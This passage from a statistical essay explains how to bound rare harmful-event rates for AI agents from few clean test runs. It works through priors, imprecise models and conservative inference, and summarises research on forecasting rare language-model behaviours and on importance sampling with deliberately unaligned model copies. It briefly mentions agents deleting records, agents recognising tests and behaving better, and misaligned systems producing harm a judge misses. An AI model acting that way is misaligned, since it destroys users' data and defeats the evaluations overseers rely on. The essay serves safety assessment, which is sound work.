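No evidence about software could justify the Beta(0.01, 1) prior, which gives even odds that θ is below about 10⁻³⁰. But removing it lowers the top of the range only from 96% to 92%, because the prior that puts half its probability on zero remains. That prior is reasonable for someone who thinks the database may reject every deletion from the agent's account. An evaluator who wants to exclude it has to inspect the account's permissions, because ten more clean runs would only support it further.

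The verdict also depends on the probability the company requires. After ten clean runs, the probability that the next run is clean ranges from 92% to 99.9%, depending on which of the five priors is used. The claim is therefore supported under every prior if the company requires 90%, but whether it meets a 95% requirement depends on the prior.

When a claim depends on the prior, the amount of testing that would settle it can be found by using the prior in the set that requires the most clean runs. Here that is the uniform prior. Under it, a 95% probability that θ is below 1 in 1,000 requires 2,994 clean runs, and a 95% probability that the next thousand runs are all clean requires 18,999.

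### How the prior's shape near zero sets the long-range forecast

Under a Beta(a, b) prior, the probability of an event in the next run after n clean ones is a/(a + b + n). Each further clean run adds one to the denominator, so the chance of m more clean runs is the product of

1 − a/(a + b + n + i), for i = 0, 1, …, m − 1.

For small x, the logarithm of 1 − x is close to −x. The logarithm of the product is therefore about −a times a sum of terms close to 1/(n + b + i), and that sum is close to ln((n + m + b)/(n + b)). Hence

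P(m more clean runs) ≈ ((n + b)/(n + m + b))ᵃ.

The formula is exact for a = 1. With ten clean runs, a thousand to come and b = 1, the fraction in brackets is 11/1,011, or about 1.1%. The prior's a is the exponent, so the chance of a thousand clean runs is 1.1% when a is 1, about 10% when a is ½, and 96% when a is 0.01. The value of b hardly matters, since changing it from 1 to 5 with a = 1 raises the chance only from 1.1% to 1.5%.

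The prior density near θ = 0 is proportional to θᵃ⁻¹, so the parameter a determines its shape there. A thousand clean runs are likely only if θ is well below 1 in 1,000, so the forecast depends on how much probability the prior puts in that region. Ten clean runs barely change the prior's shape there, because their likelihood is 0.990 at a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 1 at a rate of zero.

The clean record contains a little information about a. Before the test, the probability of ten clean runs was 9% under the uniform prior, 18% under the Jeffreys prior and 97% under Beta(0.01, 1), so the record favours a small a. But a clean record always favours the smaller of two values of a, so an evaluator who picked the best-fitting value would choose zero and conclude that the event never happens. That conclusion has the same false certainty as an error bar of zero width. One agent also has only one event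 rate, so even a long test of it reveals at most a single draw from the distribution that a describes. Learning a from data therefore requires many comparable agents.

Longer tests only shift the problem to predictions about larger numbers of runs. After a thousand clean runs, the chance that the next hundred thousand are all clean is 1% under the uniform prior, 10% under the Jeffreys prior and 95% under Beta(0.01, 1). These predictions differ almost as much as they did after the shorter test.

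### Walley's imprecise Beta model

Five priors are only a sample of what reasonable people might believe, so an evaluator may prefer to work with a whole set of priors. Martin (2023), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, II. General framework*, argues that in almost every real problem the analyst has some prior information, but not enough to specify one complete prior. A set of priors can represent this partial information.

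Peter Walley's model for pass/fail trials uses every Beta prior with a fixed strength s, whatever its mean t:

Beta(st, s(1 − t)), with t anywhere between 0 and 1.

The strength s is the prior's a + b, which is 2 for the uniform prior. As t runs from 0 to 1, the probability of an event in the next run, after k events in n trials, lies between

k/(n + s) and (k + s)/(n + s).

Before any trials, this range is 0 to 100%. After ten clean runs, it is 0 to 16.7% with s = 2 and 0 to 9.1% with s = 1. If one of the ten runs has an event, the range with s = 2 is 8.3% to 25%. The lower limit stays at zero until an event occurs, because the set contains priors that treat the event as practically impossible. After ten clean runs, the chance that the next thousand are all clean ranges from 0.01% to 100% with s = 2.

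The model reflects the uncertainty in the long-range forecast, but the analyst still has to choose s. *A Robust Bayesian Approach to Modelling Epistemic Uncertainty in Common-Cause Failure Models* (Troffaes, Walter and Kelly, 2013) shows how the usual choice of 2 can go wrong. It uses Walley's general version of the model, which covers several outcomes and lets the analyst set bounds on the prior means. In its example, an analyst expects 0.5% of failures in a system with four backup components to disable all four. None of 36 recorded failures did so. With s = 2, the expected share falls to 0.03%, a nineteenfold drop. Yet if the true share were 0.5%, there would be an 83% chance of seeing no such case in 36 failures, so the record was weak evidence for any drop.

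Troffaes and colleagues conclude that a prior strength of s = 2 makes the model update too fast when a count is zero, and they recommend a range of strengths. They set the upper end to the number of uneventful observations that should halve the upper probability of the rare outcome, since s equals that number. In their example, strengths from 1 to 10 give an expected share between 0.01% and 0.11%.

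The same question is useful when evaluating an agent. Suppose an assessor is sure only that the prior mean should be at most 5%. Ten clean runs lower the highest estimate to 0.8% if s is 2 and to 2.5% if s is 10. An agent with a 5% event rate passes ten runs 60% of the time, so the smaller reduction, to 2.5%, seems easier to defend.

### Contaminating a base prior

Another way to build a set of priors is to start from one prior and allow for it being wrong. In *ε-contamination*, the evaluator gives the base prior a weight of 1 − ε and any distribution the remaining ε, then looks for the contaminating distributions that make the claim most and least probable. For these claims, the evaluator only needs to try distributions that put all their probability on a single rate.

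Take the uniform prior as the base and the claim that θ is below 1 in 1,000. The most favourable contamination sits at zero, where a clean record is certain. Under the uniform prior, the chance of ten clean runs is 1/11, and the chance of ten clean runs together with a rate below 1 in 1,000 is 0.0995%. The highest posterior probability of the claim is therefore

((1 − ε) × 0.000995 + ε)/((1 − ε)/11 + ε).

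For ε = 1% this is 11%, compared with 1.1% for the uniform prior alone. An assessor who puts 99% weight on the uniform prior can thus reach the same answer as one who uses the Jeffreys prior. A small contamination has a large effect because ten clean runs are eleven times as likely at a rate of zero as under the uniform prior.

| Claim, after ten clean runs | Uniform prior | 1% contamination | 10% contamination |
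|---|---|---|---|
| θ is below 40% | 99.6% | 99.6% to 99.7% | 98.9% to 99.8% |
| θ is below 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 1.0% to 11% | 0.5% to 55% |
| Event in the next 1,000 runs | 98.9% | 89% to 99% | 45% to 99.5% |

Contamination suits an evaluator who can defend a base prior but not its exact shape. However, ε is hard to justify, and for rare events the answer is very sensitive to it.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

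An assessor who can't defend a complete prior may still be able to defend one or two statements about the rate. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, give the example of someone who is 80% confident, based on similar projects, that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. They warn that choosing a convenient distribution to fit this belief adds assumptions the assessor never made, and that these can determine the conclusion when there are few or no failures. *Conservative Bayesian inference* instead considers every prior consistent with the stated beliefs and reports the most pessimistic result.

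Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for the forecast that the next m runs will all be clean. The assessor divides the possible rates into intervals and gives a prior probability pᵢ to each. For the worst case, it is enough to consider priors that put each interval's probability on a single rate xᵢ within it. After n clean runs, the chance of m more is then

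φ = Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ⁺ᵐ / Σ pᵢ(1 − xᵢ)ⁿ.

Raising xᵢ makes the numerator and the denominator both smaller. The two effects on φ balance at a rate y that satisfies

φ = (1 − y)ᵐ × (n + m)/n.

The worst prior places each interval's probability at the point in that interval closest to y. That point is the upper end for intervals below y, the lower end for intervals above y, and y itself for the interval that contains it. The worst rate is an intermediate one because a much lower rate would make an event in the next m runs unlikely, while a much higher rate would probably have produced an event already.

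Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that θ is at most 1 in 10,000 and has no view on where the other 10% belongs. Before any trials, the worst prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the 10% at a rate of 100%. The guaranteed chance of a thousand clean runs is

0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.814.

Ten clean runs rule out an agent that always deletes records. The worst place for the 10% is now y = 0.48%, or about one run in 208. Putting both rates into the formula gives

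φ = (0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9952¹⁰¹⁰)/(0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9952¹⁰) = 0.819.

The ten runs raised the guarantee by half a percentage point. An agent with a failure rate of 0.48% would pass all ten runs 95% of the time, so passing them is only weak evidence against that rate.

| Clean runs observed | Guaranteed chance of 1,000 more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 81.4% |
| 10 | 81.9% |
| 100 | 83.9% |
| 1,000 | 88.1% |
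| 10,000 | 90.1% |
| No limit | 90.5% |

The guarantee cannot exceed 90.5%, because the assessor allows for a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, and an agent with that rate has a 90.5% chance of completing a thousand clean runs.

The result changes if the assessor is instead 90% confident that the event is *impossible*. The guarantee after ten clean runs is then 90.5%, and it never falls below 90% however many future runs the forecast covers. But that 90% is the assessor's own prior belief. If the assessor states no other belief, a single deletion reduces the guarantee to zero, because the event is then clearly possible and nothing the assessor has said rules out a rate close to 100%. Salako and Muhammad expect readers to find the zero too harsh, particularly after many clean runs, and answer that the method can use only what the assessor is willing to state. To get a guarantee above zero after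 a deletion, the assessor has to add a belief, such as that the rate is very probably low but not zero.

Salako and Muhammad also measured how much a full prior contributes beyond a few probabilities taken from it. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 clean runs are enough for a 99% probability that the next 46 will be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three intervals of the failure rate, divided at one in a million and one in 10,000. The same claim now needed 46,861 clean runs. So about nine-tenths of the runs in this more conservative version replace assumptions contained in the rest of the uniform prior. As the intervals become narrower and more numerous, the two required numbers of runs converge.

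Conservative inference can require more or less testing than the classical calculation, depending on the assessor's prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues calculate how far a self-driving car must travel without a fatality to give an assessor 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The classical calculation gives 275 million miles. An assessor who begins 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million, and one who begins 10% confident needs 476 million. For the agent, an assessor who begins 90% confident that θ is at most 1 in 10,000 needs 830 clean runs to guarantee a 95% probability that θ is at most 1 in 1,000. One who begins 10% confident needs 5,710. In either case, no number of clean runs can guarantee a nonzero probability that θ is below 1 in 20,000, because the assessor has not specified any confidence that it is below 1 in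 10,000.

Even with evidence from an earlier version, an updated system can need more testing than the original did. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven those 69 million miles and then receives an update that the assessor is 80% confident is no less safe. The updated car needs about 170 million fatality-free miles of its own. In the worst prior, the other 20% describes an old version that was almost perfect and a new one that is not, and no amount of good driving by the old version is evidence against that. Discarding the old record would not reduce the requirement to 69 million miles, because that figure depended on the assessor's strong confidence in the original design, and nobody has expressed the same confidence in the update. With 99% confidence that the update is no less safe, 19 million miles are enough.

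### A different worst prior for each claim

Which prior is worst depends on the question being asked. After ten clean runs, the assessor who started out 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 might ask any of three questions, and the worst place to put the remaining 10% of the prior probability is different for each.

| Outcome | Worst rate for the other 10% | Highest probability before | Highest probability after ten clean runs |
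|---|---|---|---|
| Event in the next run | 9.4% | 10.0% | 0.38% |
| Event in the next 1,000 runs | 0.48% | 18.6% | 18.1% |
| θ above 1 in 1,000 | Just above 0.1% | 10.0% | 9.9% |

Ten runs are strong evidence about the next one, even in the worst case, and almost no evidence about the next thousand.

An evaluator who finds the worst prior for one question and reuses it for another will be too optimistic. The prior that is worst for the claim about 1 in 1,000 puts the chance of an event in the next run at 0.019%, but the correct worst case is twenty times higher. Zhao and colleagues stress that such errors always make the system look safer than the stated beliefs justify. By definition, no prior in the set can give a worse answer to a question than the one that is worst for that question. A safety report that calls a prior "conservative" should therefore name the claim for which it is conservative.

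### Sets that are too wide or too narrow

If the set contains every possible prior, the trials cannot change the range. One prior in the set puts all its probability on a rate of 1 in a million and another puts it all on 50%, and ten clean runs change neither. Walley's model avoids this by using only Beta priors of a fixed strength, but Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, found that even under this model the trials don't change the range if the observations can be wrong.

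Suppose the scoring script misses 5% of deletions. An agent that deletes records in every run would then produce ten apparently clean runs with probability 0.05¹⁰, about one in ten trillion. Because this probability isn't zero, a strong enough prior can outweigh it, and the model includes priors arbitrarily close to certainty that the agent always deletes records. For example, prior odds of 10²⁰ to 1 in favour of such an agent would fall only to about ten million to one after the ten runs. The upper probability of a deletion in the next run therefore stays at 100%. With perfect scoring, one clean run would have ruled out that agent, and the range of probabilities would have narrowed as usual.

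With a single ordinary prior, an analyst can usually ignore a very small scoring error. Piatti and colleagues conclude that ignoring it is unsafe with a set of priors, because the error's effect depends on its size relative to the most extreme belief in the set. They consider this a serious objection to starting from near-ignorance in real applications. The practical remedy is to leave out beliefs that nobody holds. For example, an evaluator could cap the prior mean at 50%, so that no prior in the set makes it nearly certain that the agent always deletes records.

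A set of priors that is too narrow is harder to recognise, because agreement among the priors can be mistaken for a finding from the data. Beta(1, 1), Beta(1, 2) and Beta(1, 5) have prior means of 50%, 33% and 17%, and seem to represent quite different opinions. After ten clean runs, they give a 98.9%, 98.8% and 98.5% chance of an event in the next thousand. These forecasts agree because all three priors have a = 1, and a determines a long-range forecast. An evaluator who overlooks this might report the forecast as robust. A set for checking claims about rare events has to vary the prior's shape near zero, just as a set for checking severity scores has to vary the prior on their spread.

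### Robustness and conservatism

Salako and Muhammad distinguish robustness from conservatism. A conclusion is *robust* if it hardly changes across the set of priors, so testing robustness requires both ends of the range. A *conservative* assessment uses only the worst end, to check whether that result would still be acceptable. A set of priors that works well for one of these purposes can work poorly for the other.

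For the assessor who is 90% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the chance of a thousand more clean runs after ten clean ones is between 81.9% and 100%, depending on the rest of the prior. The chance is 100% if the prior puts 90% on a rate of zero and 10% on an agent that always deletes, because the ten clean runs rule out that agent. An estimate that varies by 18 points is not robust. But if the company requires only an 80% chance of a thousand clean runs, even the lowest estimate meets the requirement.

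The worst case also passed before the test, at 81.4%. If a company reported the 81.9% as a finding from ten runs, it would be presenting the assessor's prior confidence as evidence. By the procedure above, the prior decides the claim even though every prior in the set supports it, so the company should examine the reasons for the assessor's 90%. The worst case would fail an 85% requirement both before and after the ten runs.

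### Conflict between prior and data

Sometimes the trials conflict with the prior. Suppose an earlier version of the agent deleted records in 30% of runs. The evaluator expects the same rate from the new version and gives that expectation the weight of 20 trials, which is a Beta(6, 14) prior. The new agent then completes ten runs without deleting any records. Under this prior, the probability of that result was only 5.7%.

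The posterior mean falls from 30% to 20%, a compromise between the prior and the data. Its standard deviation is 7.2 percentage points, but would have been 8.2 if the agent had deleted records in three runs out of ten, as expected. The surprising result therefore leaves the evaluator more certain than the expected result would have. Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, trace this to the way a Beta prior averages expectation and observation, which hides how far apart the two were.

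A set of priors reacts to the conflict only if the strength varies as well as the mean. If the means run from t₁ to t₂ and the strengths from s₁ to s₂, the width of the range of posterior means is

s₂(t₂ − t₁)/(s₂ + n) + d × n(s₂ − s₁)/((s₁ + n)(s₂ + n)),

where d is the distance from the observed share of events to the nearest prior mean in the set. The second term is the reaction to conflict. It disappears if the observed share lies among the prior means or if all the priors have the same strength.

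| Result | Means 20% to 40%, strength 20 | Means 20% to 40%, strengths 5 to 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 events in 10 runs | 23.3% to 36.7% | 23.3% to 36.7% |
| 0 events in 10 runs | 13.3% to 26.7% | 6.7% to 26.7% |

With a fixed strength, the range is 13.3 points wide whatever the agent does. With variable strength, it widens to 20 points after the surprising record, because the evaluator no longer knows whether to trust the earlier version's history or the new runs. Walter and Coolen also propose a more elaborate set that becomes narrower than usual when the data match the prior especially well, though they acknowledge that such sets are harder to work with.

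After ten clean runs, this check can cast doubt on a pessimistic prior but not on one that assumed the agent was safe. Beta(0.01, 1) gave a clean record a probability of 97%, but an agent with a true event rate of 1 in 200 would also pass ten runs 95% of the time. A good match between the prior and the result is therefore little evidence that the agent is as safe as the prior assumed, and an optimistic prior about a rare event needs support from evidence other than the clean runs.

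## Other evidence that can support a claim about rare events

When the prior largely determines whether a claim holds, an evaluator can repeat the same test many more times, build a better prior from earlier models, or look for a different kind of evidence. The choice depends on how much a series of trials without a failure can change a person's opinion, whatever their prior.

### How far clean trials can shift the odds

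Suppose an agent's event rate is either θ₁, which is unacceptable, or θ₀, which is lower and acceptable. After n clean trials, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio

Λ = ((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀))ⁿ.

As in the two-rate example, this factor does not depend on the prior. Cutting the odds by a factor F requires Λ to be at most 1/F, which gives

n ≥ ln F / ln((1 − θ₀)/(1 − θ₁)) ≈ ln F/(θ₁ − θ₀).

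Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, derives this formula in her July 2026 preprint and sets the acceptable rate at half the unacceptable one. Halving the odds that the rate is 1% rather than 0.5% takes 0.6931/0.005038 = 137.6 clean trials, which rounds up to the 138 mentioned earlier.

| Cut in the odds | 1% against 0.5% | 0.1% against 0.05% | 0.01% against 0.005% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
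| Factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

If both rates are a hundred times lower, so is the difference between them, and the evaluator needs about a hundred times as many trials. Lowering the acceptable rate does little to reduce the number of trials needed. Even if acceptable agents never caused the event, it would take 69 trials without the event to halve the odds that an agent has a 1% rate, and 230 to cut those odds to a tenth.

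Ten clean runs lower the odds that the true failure rate is 1% rather than 0.5% by only 5%. If the unacceptable rate is twice the acceptable one, ten clean runs halve its odds only when it is at least 12.6%, and cut them tenfold only when it is at least 34%. Kaur makes the same calculation for 100,000 trials, the largest test a developer could afford, and finds that a clean record cannot halve the odds of any rate below about 1.4 in 100,000. She argues that claims about rarer harms need other evidence rather than larger benchmarks.

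One deletion in the ten runs would have been far more informative than none. The likelihood ratio for a 1% deletion rate against 0.5% would have been 2 × (0.99/0.995)⁹ = 1.91, nearly doubling the odds of the higher rate. By Kaur's comparison, a clean record of ten runs is stronger evidence than a single event only if the rate in dispute is above about 7%. For a test with 520 prompts, that threshold falls to 0.13%.

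The factor Λ is the same for everyone only because each hypothesis is a single exact rate. The claim that θ is below 1 in 1,000 and its opposite each cover a range of rates, so the factor depends on the assessor's prior. Under the uniform prior, ten clean runs multiply the odds of that claim by 11, almost entirely by ruling out high rates. For an assessor who had already excluded rates above 1% and spread the prior evenly below that, the same runs would raise the odds by only 5%.

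The prior also affects how large a factor the evaluator needs. Under Kaur's decision rule, a developer may release the agent once the odds of the unacceptable rate fall to 1/L, where L is the loss from releasing an unsafe agent divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. If L is 100, an evaluator who starts with even odds needs a factor of 100 from the record, while one who starts with odds of 1 to 10 needs only a factor of 10.

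### Tests that an unsafe agent would rarely pass

Instead of running more trials, an evaluator can look for a test that unsafe agents usually fail and acceptable ones usually pass. Let q₁ be the probability that one complete run of the test triggers the event in an unsafe system, and q₀ the same probability for an acceptable system. A clean result multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by

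(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 90% and q₀ is 10%, this ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. Kaur measures evidence in bits, where one bit is a factor of two in the odds, so one clean result provides log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. An evaluator comparing rates of 1% and 0.5% would need 437 ordinary clean trials to get as much evidence. At 0.1% and 0.05%, Kaur puts the number at roughly 4,400.

A high q₁ alone does not make a clean result strong evidence. If the test triggers the event in 90% of unsafe systems (q₁) and 85% of acceptable ones (q₀), a clean result raises the odds that the system is acceptable by a factor of only 1.5. Five clean results raise them by a factor of 7.6, which is less than a single clean result from the better test does. Red-team reports often give an attack success rate, which resembles q₁ but does not measure q₀.

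The evaluator also has to count trials correctly. If an expert spends a day trying to make the agent delete records, adapting each of a hundred prompts to the previous reply, Kaur counts the whole day as one trial. A second trial has to start from scratch with a different operator or random seed.

To find q₁, the evaluator has to run the test on a *positive control*, a reference system known to have the dangerous ability or tendency. For the deletion test, this might be a copy of the agent, trained to delete records. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests catch them. The measured q₁ may still be too high for the agent being evaluated. An agent trained to delete records may do so more readily than one that picked up the tendency by accident, and an agent that recognises the test may behave better than the control did.

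Finding q₀ is even harder, because it requires a system already known to be acceptable. When no such system is available, Kaur suggests using an upper limit on q₀. If q₁ is 90% and the evaluator can only defend the claim that q₀ is below 50%, a clean result still gives a factor of at least five.

If the reference systems are run only a few times, their event rates are also uncertain. Suppose the event occurs in nine of ten runs of the unsafe reference system and one of ten runs of the acceptable one. With uniform priors, the next run is clean with probability 2/12 for the first and 10/12 for the second. One clean result from the new agent therefore multiplies the odds that it is acceptable rather than unsafe by 5, compared with 9 if q₁ and q₀ were known to be exactly 90% and 10%. Three clean results multiply the odds by 55, compared with 9³ = 729 if the rates were known. The factor grows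 more slowly when the rates are uncertain because a series of clean results also suggests that the test is worse at catching unsafe agents than the reference runs indicated.

This approach suits an evaluator with very few runs, provided someone can also test the reference systems. But it distinguishes between kinds of agent and does not measure an event rate. It replaces the prior on θ with the assumption that any dangerous agent would resemble the positive control. An agent that misreads one instruction in 100,000 and then deletes everything would pass the test almost as often as an agent that never deletes anything.

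### Extrapolating from the most dangerous queries

A test run with no harmful outputs looks the same whether the chance of harm was one in a thousand or one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures that chance for each query, as the probability that one sampled output shows the behaviour (the query's *elicitation probability*). It then uses the highest values to forecast what will happen with many more queries. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, whose models they tested.

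The forecast relies on extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, maxima follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume one of these, the Gumbel family, for the score

ψ = −ln(−ln p).

For very high scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above ψ then falls along a straight line, aψ + b. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation and extend it. The score exceeded by one query in N is therefore

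ψ(N) = −(ln N + b)/a.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, to 2.67 for one query in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, although no query in the evaluation had a probability near that. The extrapolation also magnifies errors. If the value for one query in 1,000 had been 10^(−4.5) instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast would have been 0.3%.

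For their main test, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They computed the probability that a model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation per query. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Their forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a log-normal curve fitted to all the observed values. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, and the log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

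They also report that 72% of the extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average error was calculated from the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. An evaluator who makes one forecast can't tell which group it belongs to, and the method does not yet provide an uncertainty range.

The forecasts were more accurate when Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a key term. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. But a hundred answers are too few to measure a probability far below 1%, so this test involved much higher probabilities, which left less room for large errors.

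They also tested how different system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) affect multiple-choice answers about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points when no prompt in the evaluation had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

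Instead of using a prior, the method assumes that the straight line continues beyond the observed queries. This assumption fails if a rarer kind of query behaves differently. For example, if one query in 50,000 uses a phrasing that almost always gets past the model's refusals, 98% of 1,000-query evaluations will contain no such query, and their ten highest scores will not reflect the risk. The method also assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation, but attackers adapt their queries to the model.

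This does not help someone who has only ten clean runs. Ten pass/fail runs of one task cover a single query, and its observed share of failures is zero, so its score is minus infinity. Even if the evaluator had ten different queries and knew their exact probabilities, the ten highest scores would be the whole sample rather than its tail.

### Estimating a rare probability with an altered model

Jones and colleagues mostly used one fixed sentence as a stand-in for harm because sampling enough complete answers took too much computation. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the computation needed. They first showed that a single answer can mislead. Of 313 harmful requests to the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% produced a harmful answer when they took only the model's most likely answer, and 74% produced at least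 one when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

Their method is *importance sampling*. They draw answers from a copy of the model altered to produce harmful answers more often, and then correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer x gets the weight

w(x) = P(x under the original model)/P(x under the altered copy),

and the estimate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers drawn. Suppose the original gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the copy once in five, with every harmful answer made 2,000 times as likely. In 500 answers from the copy, about 100 will be harmful, each with a weight of 1/2,000. The estimate is (100/2,000)/500, or 1 in 10,000. Five hundred answers from the original would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

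Angell and colleagues tested five small open-weight models and obtained estimates close to those from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They say that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. But at that level, 10,000 ordinary samples contain about one harmful answer, so the comparison cannot confirm the estimate very precisely.

They also had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request, the estimated probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. A precise estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to the risk when another user words the same request differently.

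To forecast risk on new queries, they measured 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the worst-case risk among the rest. The predictions were good, but the split was random, so nearly every original request had rewordings in both groups. The result is therefore better evidence about new wordings of known requests than about new requests. The calculation also uses only the observed distribution of risks, so it gives zero probability to any risk higher than the highest measured.

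*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) tests the same general idea on much rarer events. The method retrains a copy of the model until the chosen event becomes common, then reweights the copy's outputs to estimate the event's probability in the original model. The paper checks these estimates on events whose probabilities could be measured independently, such as whether a particular word appears in a short text. The tests covered more than 300 events across two small models, with probabilities down to about one in a billion. For word events rarer than one in ten million on the smaller model, 95% of estimates, each based on 128 samples, typically fell within a factor of about 15 of the true value.

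Those 128 samples do not include the 38,400 texts generated to prepare the copy for each word event. This preparation is worthwhile only when the event is rare enough. In a harder test with several target words in a fixed order, the method was less efficient than ordinary sampling for events with a probability above about 1 in 10,000.

Importance sampling needs no prior on the event's probability, but the altered copy must reach every important route to the event. Suppose 90% of an agent's harmful outputs come from a misunderstanding and 10% from obeying a malicious instruction, and that the copy almost always takes the second route. Most estimates will be about ten times too low, yet the weights of the sampled outputs may look stable. Yang and colleagues warn that observed weights cannot guarantee that the copy has covered unseen routes. Angell and colleagues also note that a sufficiently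 capable misaligned system could produce harm that the automated judge fails to recognise.

Long agent runs make the weights harder to control, because each weight is the product of one probability ratio per token. If the original model's probability were 5% higher than the copy's at every token, the weight would be about 11 after 50 tokens and about 10²¹ after 1,000. The evaluator would also need access to the model's parameters and hundreds of new runs, so this method doesn't help when the budget allows only ten runs.

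### What output probabilities can add to ten agent runs

An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities may still learn more from the ten existing runs. Yang and colleagues compute their reference values by going through ordinary texts word by word and adding up the probability that the target word comes next, stopping if it appears. The average of these sums is an unbiased estimate of how often the word appears, even if it appeared in none of the texts.

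The same calculation could apply to an agent, although none of the three papers tried it. At each step of a clean run, the evaluator would calculate the probability that the agent's next command was a deletion, or estimate it by sampling that step many times. Adding these probabilities gives each run a risk estimate instead of a zero. Suppose the total is 1 in 100,000 for nine of the ten runs and 1 in 200 for the other, in which the agent nearly misread its instructions. The average is 0.051%, or about 1 in 2,000. Its standard error is 0.050%, almost as large as the estimate, because nearly all the measured risk comes from one run.

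An evaluator can use this average to show that an agent is dangerous much more easily than to show that it is safe. An unbiased estimate that is never negative has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true value (Markov's inequality). The evaluator can therefore divide 0.051% by 20 and conclude with 95% confidence that the deletion rate is at least 1 in 40,000, whereas ten clean outcomes alone could not rule out a rate of zero.

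No similar rule gives a useful upper bound. Ten runs will probably miss a situation that arises once in fifty runs, and all ten totals may then be tiny. To infer a low rate from them, the evaluator must assume that the ten runs included the situations where most of the danger arises. Without that assumption, the 95% upper bound on the deletion rate is still about 26%, because a quarter of all runs could lead to a situation where deletion is certain, and ten runs might not include one.
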